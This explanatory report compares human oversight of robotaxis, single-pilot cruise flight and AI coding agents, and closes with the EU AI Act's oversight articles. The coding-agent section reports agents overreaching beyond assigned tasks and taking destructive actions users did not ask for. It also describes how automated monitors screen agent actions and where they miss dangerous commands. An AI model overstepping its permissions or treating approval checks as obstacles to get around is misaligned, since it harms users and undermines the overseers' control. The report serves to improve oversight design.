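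Few rules governed remote staff. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no federal standards for them, and according to its correspondence from February, Florida was the only state that required them to be in the US. Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and began work on a bill.

Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, describes two incidents in November 2026. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get round police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing repeated entries into active work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides for customers everywhere. The ban concerned the cars' driving, not their remote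 support, and more remote staff would not prevent such mistakes if the software did not detect that it needed help.

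## The proposal to leave one pilot in the cockpit during cruise

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. Aircraft makers have proposed relaxing this requirement during cruise, the long, level part of a flight, so that one pilot can sleep while the other flies alone.

### What the makers propose

The proposal is called extended minimum crew operations, or eMCO. Both pilots handle take-off and landing. During cruise, with the autopilot on and no faults or bad weather expected, one pilot leaves the controls for up to two and a half hours. That pilot serves as a backup but may be asleep. This differs from single-pilot operations, in which only one pilot is aboard for the whole flight.

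Pilots can already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, and then have 20 minutes to wake up fully. Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and aircraft makers want to reduce the number needed. Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about smaller crews in 2017, according to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a project to introduce smaller crews on long flights by 2025.

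EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They reviewed earlier research, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the conclusion applies more to present cockpits than to future ones.

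### The Lufthansa flight of February 2024

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 199 passengers and six crew. The captain went to the toilet, and the first officer lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit. The aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with no pilot in charge, according to Spanish investigators' findings reported in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* (Stambaugh, 2025). *Single Pilot Operations?*, by Malta's accident investigators (BAAI), says the first officer lost consciousness because of a seizure from an undiagnosed neurological condition, a couple of minutes after the captain left.

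*A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024* reports that after eight minutes away from the cockpit, the captain tried the door code several times and called on the intercom, but nobody answered. He then entered an emergency code, which opens the door after a delay. Before the delay ended, the first officer opened the door by hand. The first officer had been alone for 11 minutes and looked ill. The captain took over and landed in Madrid.

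The autopilot kept the aircraft stable throughout, which supports the makers' view that a pilot often has little to do during cruise. But the captain found the problem only because he was awake and wanted to return to the cockpit. If he had just begun a two-and-a-half-hour rest, something else would have had to detect the seizure and wake him.

Lufthansa once required a cabin crew member to stay in the cockpit whenever a pilot left, but later changed the procedure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025). The crew member could not have flown the aircraft but would probably have noticed the seizure and called the captain back.

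### Noticing that a pilot is incapacitated

Sudden, complete incapacitation is rare. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) estimates its frequency from death and hospital admission rates in the general population, adjusted because pilots are healthier. For pilots aged 55 to 64, the estimates range from 0.06 to 1.04 cases per million hours. The rates for pilots under 45 are at least 17 times lower. Partial incapacitation, such as confusion, is probably more common, but nobody records it systematically.

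With two pilots in the cockpit, each can notice when something is wrong with the other. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. If a cabin crew member checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, even if every check caught the problem. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

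Boeing has a system that displays a message when a pilot has not touched certain controls for a set time, but during a quiet cruise a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them. Regular prompts that the pilot must answer, like those of a ship's watch alarm, would avoid this problem. They would probably have revealed the Lufthansa first officer's seizure, though a confused pilot might still answer them out of habit.

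Cameras and body sensors monitoring a pilot have the same trade-off between missed problems and false alarms as the cameras in Uber's test cars. Roelen and colleagues warn that a system set to avoid false alarms might take several minutes to detect that a pilot was asleep or dead. Privacy law and pilots' objections could also rule out some medical sensors. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that matched a fellow crew member's ability to detect incapacitation.

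### Drowsy and bored

Pilots flying alone more often have trouble staying alert than lose consciousness. For *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* (2025), Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier tested five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 03:00 after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 06:30 the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the other seat, wearing electrodes that recorded his sleep.

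Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. Over the first 90 minutes, their captains' average sleepiness rose from 5 to 8.5 on a nine-point scale, and boredom rose from 4.5 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Workload fell from 2.5 to 1, the lowest score on a five-point scale. Across all five crews, four captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

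The captains could not have coffee or food, which would normally have helped. To avoid waking their colleagues, they also moved less and made fewer calls, which would probably happen on real flights too. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being alone from the effects of a short night and a long, dull task.

Two-pilot crews also get tired. In the researchers' survey, which had about 6,300 usable responses, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other impairment. Many had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. But a second pilot who is awake can talk to a drowsy one or take over.

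### Waking the other pilot

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair performance for up to 35 minutes. To test its effect, Fischer and colleagues interrupted the other three crews after 67 minutes with news that their destination airport had closed. Three minutes later, when the resting pilots had been awake for about four minutes, the researchers simulated an engine fire. The two crews that had completed their rest period faced the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke.

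| Average time from the fire warning | Awake for about an hour (2 crews) | Just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Crew presses the engine's fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Crew releases the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Crew releases the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. Clearing the warning (last row) took longer on average in the group with newly woken pilots, but this step is not urgent, and one crew that took 11 minutes raised the average. More worryingly, one of the three newly woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so the captain had to do both jobs.

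These results are weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The groups were tiny, and the newly woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could record had woken from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep at night would probably be harder. Another weakness is that the experiment measured speed, which sleep inertia affects less than accuracy.

Some emergencies leave a sleeping pilot no time to recover from sleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. Extra pilots resting on today's long flights face the same danger, but they leave two colleagues at the controls.

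One safeguard against grogginess is to make the resting pilot wait before helping. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested a 15-minute wait with nine crews in an A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, and in 11 of the 18 runs the returning pilot broke the rule by operating equipment or joining in decisions early. These pilots had not slept, so they had less reason to hold back. But a groggy captain who sees a colleague struggling may be just as unwilling to wait, and people are poor judges of their own grogginess.

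### Decisions without a second opinion

The A350 experiment also tested how well a pilot makes decisions alone. In one scenario, a passenger's illness worsened, improved, then became critical. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. The captain was resting, so the co-pilot had to decide when to call for help.

The hydraulic failure was much harder. The co-pilots' median rating of mental demand before the captain resumed work was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 for the medical emergency. Two gave the hydraulic failure the maximum of 10, though two others gave it zero. One co-pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the failure, and noticed only because this triggered another warning.

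In the medical scenario, one co-pilot diverted to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and discovered the mistake only while explaining his decision to the captain. In eight runs across both scenarios, the co-pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed the airport. Some of these changes may have been matters of judgement. No crew flew the scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so it is unclear whether two pilots would have noticed the closure.

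All nine co-pilots called the captain promptly after the first hydraulic warning because their instructions required it. When a passenger fell ill, four called early and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Many pilots worried about waking a captain for no good reason. Clear rules about when to call should help, but it is difficult to write one for an illness that worsens gradually.

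### Toilet breaks

Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the two and a half hours one pilot would spend alone under the proposal. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped to the seat in case of turbulence. If that pilot could not wait, a colleague would have to wake up and take over while still groggy.

Shortening the time each pilot spends alone would help with this and with boredom, but it would leave the other pilot less time to sleep. In the A320 experiment, pilots took about 14 minutes to fall asleep and had to wake 20 minutes before the rest period ended. A 90-minute period would therefore allow at most 56 minutes of sleep, compared with 116 minutes in the full two and a half hours.

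### Who would be better rested?

Aircraft makers argue that modern aircraft already have enough automation for one pilot to manage cruise, and that new systems could reduce workload, monitor the pilot and keep the aircraft safe if the pilot became incapacitated. Supporters also point out that automation has replaced the flight engineer, navigator and radio operator who flew with the two pilots on 1950s airliners. But taking one of the two remaining pilots out of the cockpit removes the only person who can check the other's work or take over.

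Supporters also say planned rest would reduce fatigue. In the A320 experiment, the two first officers who had a full rest period slept for an average of 99 minutes. Afterwards, one felt much less tired than his captain, while the other felt just as tired. The researchers followed them for less than an hour, and the benefits may take longer to appear.

The benefit also depends on how many pilots the flight has now. eMCO gives a crew of two more chance to sleep, but it removes colleagues who share the work from a crew of three or four. Zon and Roelen expected no economic benefit unless regulators also extended the hours that two pilots may fly. Under those longer limits, waking a colleague early could leave the crew without enough rest to reach the destination legally, which would give the lone pilot another reason to delay calling for help.

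Pilots' unions reject the proposal. The German union Vereinigung Cockpit, quoted in Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*, opposes having one pilot at the controls in any phase of flight and says nobody has shown that eMCO reduces fatigue. It also doubts that a second pilot on the ground could help, because of connection delays and the risk of cyberattack. In its campaign *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF, a federation of transport unions, calls smaller crews cost-cutting presented as innovation.

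Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the international pilots' federation said the 2025 study validated its concerns but was not a final verdict. The federation is right to be cautious, because although the study supports the unions on cross-checking and incapacitation, failing to demonstrate equivalent safety does not prove that eMCO is more dangerous.

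### What equivalent safety requires

EASA requires eMCO to be as safe overall as flying with two pilots at the controls. In principle, a small extra risk in cruise could be acceptable if better-rested pilots made fewer mistakes on landing. To show this, the makers would have to measure both effects, which nobody has done so far.

Accidents are too rare to settle the question directly. Suppose that crews with two pilots at the controls have one fatal accident in cruise per 100 million hours (an invented figure). If eMCO had the same rate, r, the chance of seeing no accidents in n hours would be:

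P = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, or after 300 million hours. A trial would need that many hours without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that eMCO was no worse. If 1,000 flights a day each had five hours with one pilot at the controls, the trial would take about 160 years.

Incapacitation is more frequent. At the rates estimated for pilots aged 55 to 64, those 1,000 daily flights would have anywhere from one sudden, complete incapacitation every nine years to about two a year. But most of the affected flights might land safely, as the Lufthansa flight did, so a few years without an accident would be little evidence of how well the safeguards worked.

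Regulators therefore have to check whether a replacement does each of the second pilot's tasks equally well. Zon and Roelen's target for detecting incapacitation is 90 seconds, the average time a colleague takes to notice it. Cross-checking is harder to specify because a colleague can question almost any decision, including one nobody thought to program a computer to check.

Testing each replacement separately can also miss problems that occur together. One captain in the A320 experiment thought a lone pilot might become so tired that they posed a bigger problem in an emergency than the colleague who had just woken. The worst case may be an emergency in which one pilot is exhausted and the other is still groggy.

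### The rules in late 2026

As of late 2026, Europe still requires two pilots at the controls, apart from short breaks and naps. In January 2025 EASA postponed its target date for a decision on smaller crews, from 2027 to 2030 (Mexico Business News, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). It plans first to study "smart cockpit" systems that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, which could make flights safer even with two pilots at the controls. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is also moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

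In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration restricted a different arrangement, flights with only one pilot aboard, when it stopped granting exemptions that let one person fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the agency found widespread rule-breaking, and that these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Cessnas approved for one pilot. The comparison suggests that flying alone is riskier in a cockpit designed for two, although poor training may explain part of the difference. It can't show how much a second pilot helps, because both groups had only one pilot aboard.

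## One person approving the actions of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent writes code and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it pauses for the programmer's permission before many of those commands. The programmer can have dozens or even hundreds of these small decisions to make in a day, while a pilot alone in cruise may have almost nothing to decide for two hours.

### The approval loop

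Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the code, finds that a software package is missing and writes a command to install it. Before running the command, it shows it to the programmer, who can refuse it or approve it once. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also lets the programmer approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. If the programmer approves, the agent runs the command, reads the result and proposes the next command. It may try another approach if the programmer refuses.

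One task can involve many approval requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default requested approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

The person who approves a coding agent's actions usually oversees it alone and also wants the task finished. Refusing a command delays the task immediately, while approving one nearly always turns out well, and when it doesn't, the damage may not appear until later.

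An agent's approval request may not give the user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In a collection of 290 reports of agents damaging files, absent or poorly informed user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information (some reports fall into both groups). Since the collection contains only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often a request prevented damage.

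Some harmful actions, such as reading a file of passwords, also leave no trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was higher among developers who knew of security problems involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This second gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems.

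### What users do with the requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less scrutiny as their number grows.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a user is inattentive. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97% of them. The rejection rate for plans is more revealing. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they evidently do push back when a question is about something they care about, though rejecting a plan may only mean that they want a different design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval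 may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't treat it as proof of trust.

By mid-2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Experienced users also oversee the agent differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

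Anthropic thinks new users check each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. Some interruptions also aren't safety checks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

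A user can step away from an agent that waits for approval, but interrupting an agent requires vigilance. The user has to notice the problem in time, and a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

The best evidence on approval fatigue comes from an experiment Anthropic ran before it changed Claude Code's default settings. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated screening system.

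| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline looks like a vigilance decrement, but it accounts for only about 36 of the testers' 910 misses, or 4%. If they had kept catching 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. The testers caught only 17% almost from the start, whereas Mackworth's observers began by catching 84% of the signals. Most testers probably either didn't read the requests or saw no reason to care.

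The testers were working in a test environment without their own files, so they had less reason to care than a programmer at work would. Those who had answered 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or response criterion. The company also sells the system that won the comparison. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

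### What replaced routine requests in 2026

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. Actions that only read files, or edit files inside the project, go ahead. A second AI model, a classifier, evaluates the rest. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

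The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex in April, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three,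 whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

The coding tool Cursor has also made automated review the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

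Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. This would be more worrying than tiredness, which a tester may recover from after a lunch break.

They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can follow, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. In their account, the agent also does the work that used to exercise the user's judgement, so the user's skill fades and the user has to rely even more on shortcuts.

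Training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as successes, a tired user's quick approvals could lead later models to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

The position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. In studies of chatbots, people mistook a fluent style or the presence of citations for accuracy. Another study measured weaker connectivity between brain regions in people while they wrote essays with a language model. But measurements taken during use can't show a lasting loss of ability, and writing an essay is different from overseeing an agent. In more relevant research, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, which shows that they used shortcuts but not that their skills had declined.

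The paper also cites one developer who found the approval loop "stultifying" and another who described babysitting the agent's output. These self-reports are good evidence that the work is unpleasant, but weaker evidence of how much the developers miss, because people are poor judges of that.

The rest of the argument relies on analogy with older automation, especially Bainbridge's work on plant operators and research on pilots. The analogy is reasonable for fading skill but weaker for emergencies, because a programmer can usually pause an agent and read for an hour, while a plant operator can't pause a chemical reaction.

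A direct test would be to follow people for months as they oversee agents and count how many planted errors they catch when rested. Rest restored the attention of Mackworth's observers, so any decline that remained after rest would suggest fading skill. Anthropic's experiment can't separate lost attention from fading skill because it measured each tester only once.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support, although their interruptions aren't necessarily better. There is good evidence that people check agents' actions poorly, but the idea that checking makes them worse at it is still a hypothesis.

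### Surveys of mental fatigue

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). According to Rogelberg's *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026), workers in the survey whose use of AI required a high level of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload.

Researchers define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. In Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had ever experienced it. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that the share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing.

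These effects are modest, and the survey can't show that oversight caused them. People with demanding jobs may both oversee more AI and feel more tired. The definition also includes the cause, so workers have to judge both whether they are exhausted and why. The survey didn't measure how many of the AI's errors people missed.

Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. Reviewing code they hadn't written most often received these ratings, followed closely by tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. An agent can save a programmer hours of typing but leave mostly difficult work, much as the designers Bainbridge described left operators with the tasks they could not automate.

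### A model of a reviewer who tires

If each request uses up some attention, requesting approval for everything could be less safe than requesting it for some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple formula:

Reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Reliability is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. Load is the number of requests they have reviewed, and capacity is the number they can review before they start to tire. Beyond that point, each request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25:

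| Load | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 − 0.02 × 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.02 × 25 | 50% |
| 65 | 1 − 0.02 × 40 | 20% |

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

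If all 125 actions go to the reviewer, the first 25 get perfect attention, the next 40 get less and less, and the last 60 get the minimum. Average reliability is about 49%. If only 80 go to the reviewer, the average rises to about 65%, but the other 45 run unchecked and some of them are dangerous. The best threshold balances the loss of reliability against the harm from unchecked actions.

In the simulation, the best result came from sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer, which let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

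The result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not fit to any real person. The curve guarantees that too many requests will do harm, so the simulation shows how much harm they would do if people tired this way. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. Turan also chose hard cases and labelled them without a second person, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

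The 64% is therefore not a target for real products. With a capacity of 50, the best rate in the same simulation was 72%. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. Reducing the number of requests helped only if the important ones remained and the rest were removed.

### Which remedies work on people

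Researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies on people who approve an agent's actions.

| Remedy | Tested on people approving an agent's actions? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-chosen requests | Yes, with no improvement in a short session | Turan's simulation |
| Automated screening | Yes, and it caught far more than people did | Developers' tests on real and invented actions |
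| Breaks | Apparently not | Rest restored detection in Mackworth's clock test |
| Task rotation | Apparently not | Gruber's eight students did better when they switched senses |
| Seeded test cases | Only to measure people, not to improve them | Practice with frequent signals improved later detection |
| A separate human reviewer | Apparently not | Mixed results from pairs in laboratories |

Yan (2026) tested the effect of fewer approval requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

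One group had to approve every action and blocked 60% of the seven that overreached. For a second group, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. This group blocked only 54% of the seven, even though it had fewer harmless requests to review. A third group wrote rules in advance, such as never spending money without asking. They saw about 11 requests each and blocked 40% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them.

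Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan's experiment doesn't test the effect of fatigue, the main reason for reducing the number of requests. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since in every group more than 80% of those who saw a request to phone the airport about a flight approved it. Still, the experiment suggests that people approve overreaching actions even when they aren't tired and have few requests to read.

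This limits what breaks and rotation can achieve. Both are easy to arrange, because an agent can wait while its overseer rests. But if Anthropic's figures apply more widely, a break would at best raise the share of dangerous commands a user catches from 5% back to 17%. Rotation might do more over months if people spend part of the time writing code themselves to keep their skills.

Planted errors, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls canaries, can test whether an overseer is paying attention. Missing one could trigger a break or retraining. Canaries might also improve detection directly, because people who expect danger to be more common should be more willing to report it. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting them can be harmless, since only the text on the screen has to change. The paper warns that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could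 misuse the results to judge performance.

A separate reviewer would remove the conflict of interest, since that person wouldn't be waiting for the task to finish. But they would know less about the task, and if they handled requests from many programmers, they would face the same limits on fan-out as a robotaxi adviser. Similarly, OpenAI says it uses a separate agent as its reviewer because the agent doing the work may treat an approval request as just another obstacle.

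More informative requests might help too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on a single line. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed files were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Those developers may simply be more careful, so an experiment is needed to test whether more informative requests make a difference.

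### The case for less step-by-step checking

Automated screening has the strongest results of these remedies, and it supports a broader argument that current agents need less human checking at each step. Most of their actions are easy to undo. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The agents have also improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people catch only one dangerous command in seven, removing approval requests loses little protection and saves a lot of time.

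Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and people working on fragile systems may have preferred manual approval.

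Screening also fails in some of the most important cases. The 17% miss rate for real overreaching actions comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks for some work to be cleaned up, for instance, hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), screening systems that read only the text of a command, including Claude Code's, failed to prevent harm in many dangerous test tasks. A system that also had information about the command's effects did much better, which suggests that people, too, need to see more than the command.

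Screening does better than a typical user clicking through requests, but someone who reads every command may still do better than screening. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At 0.8%, a million actions would still include about 8,000 that nobody can undo. Legal duties may also require a human overseer for some uses. For routine work, though, the case against approving every step is strong. A programmer's attention is probably better directed at the plan, the finished code and the few commands that could do lasting damage.

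When an agent asks for approval less often, its user faces a problem that Bainbridge described, having to step in without having followed the work. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the agent may have worked alone for hours, and the user has to judge a difficult request. Unlike the pilot of an aircraft in trouble, the user can take as long as they need to catch up, but this helps only if they do so before clicking "approve".

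## The European Union's AI Act and its requirements for human overseers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 covers what the overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 covers who may do the job. Neither article limits how much one person may oversee, or for how long.

High-risk systems are either AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, or AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Autopilots and robotaxis mostly fall outside Article 14, because the Act leaves aircraft, ships, trains and cars to their own safety laws. A coding agent isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for a listed purpose.

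The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

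The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example: a recruiter checking an AI ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that it handles career breaks badly |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remembers that a low score can make a good application look weak |
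| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knows what a score of 62 means |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Interviews someone it ranked last |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halts the automatic rejection emails |

The Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This overlaps with automation complacency, but an overseer who checks every output can still be swayed by it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites a study of 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. Accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. If experience did not protect them, a warning about automation bias may not help much either.

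The duty in clause 4(b) is also hard to test. An employer can show that a recruiter attended a course on automation bias, but would find it harder to show that the recruiter still remembered it at the end of a long afternoon. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether overseers recognise the bias and whether oversight is "effective".

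Explanations meant to help overseers interpret an AI system's output can lead to worse decisions. The EDPS paper cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong AI recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A tool that nominally satisfies clause 4(c) could therefore make clause 4(b) harder to satisfy.

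An overseer's power to override a system means little without the time to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. On paper, advisers had the power described in clause 4(d) because they could change the category, but the EDPS reports that excessive workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines made this difficult. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

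### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

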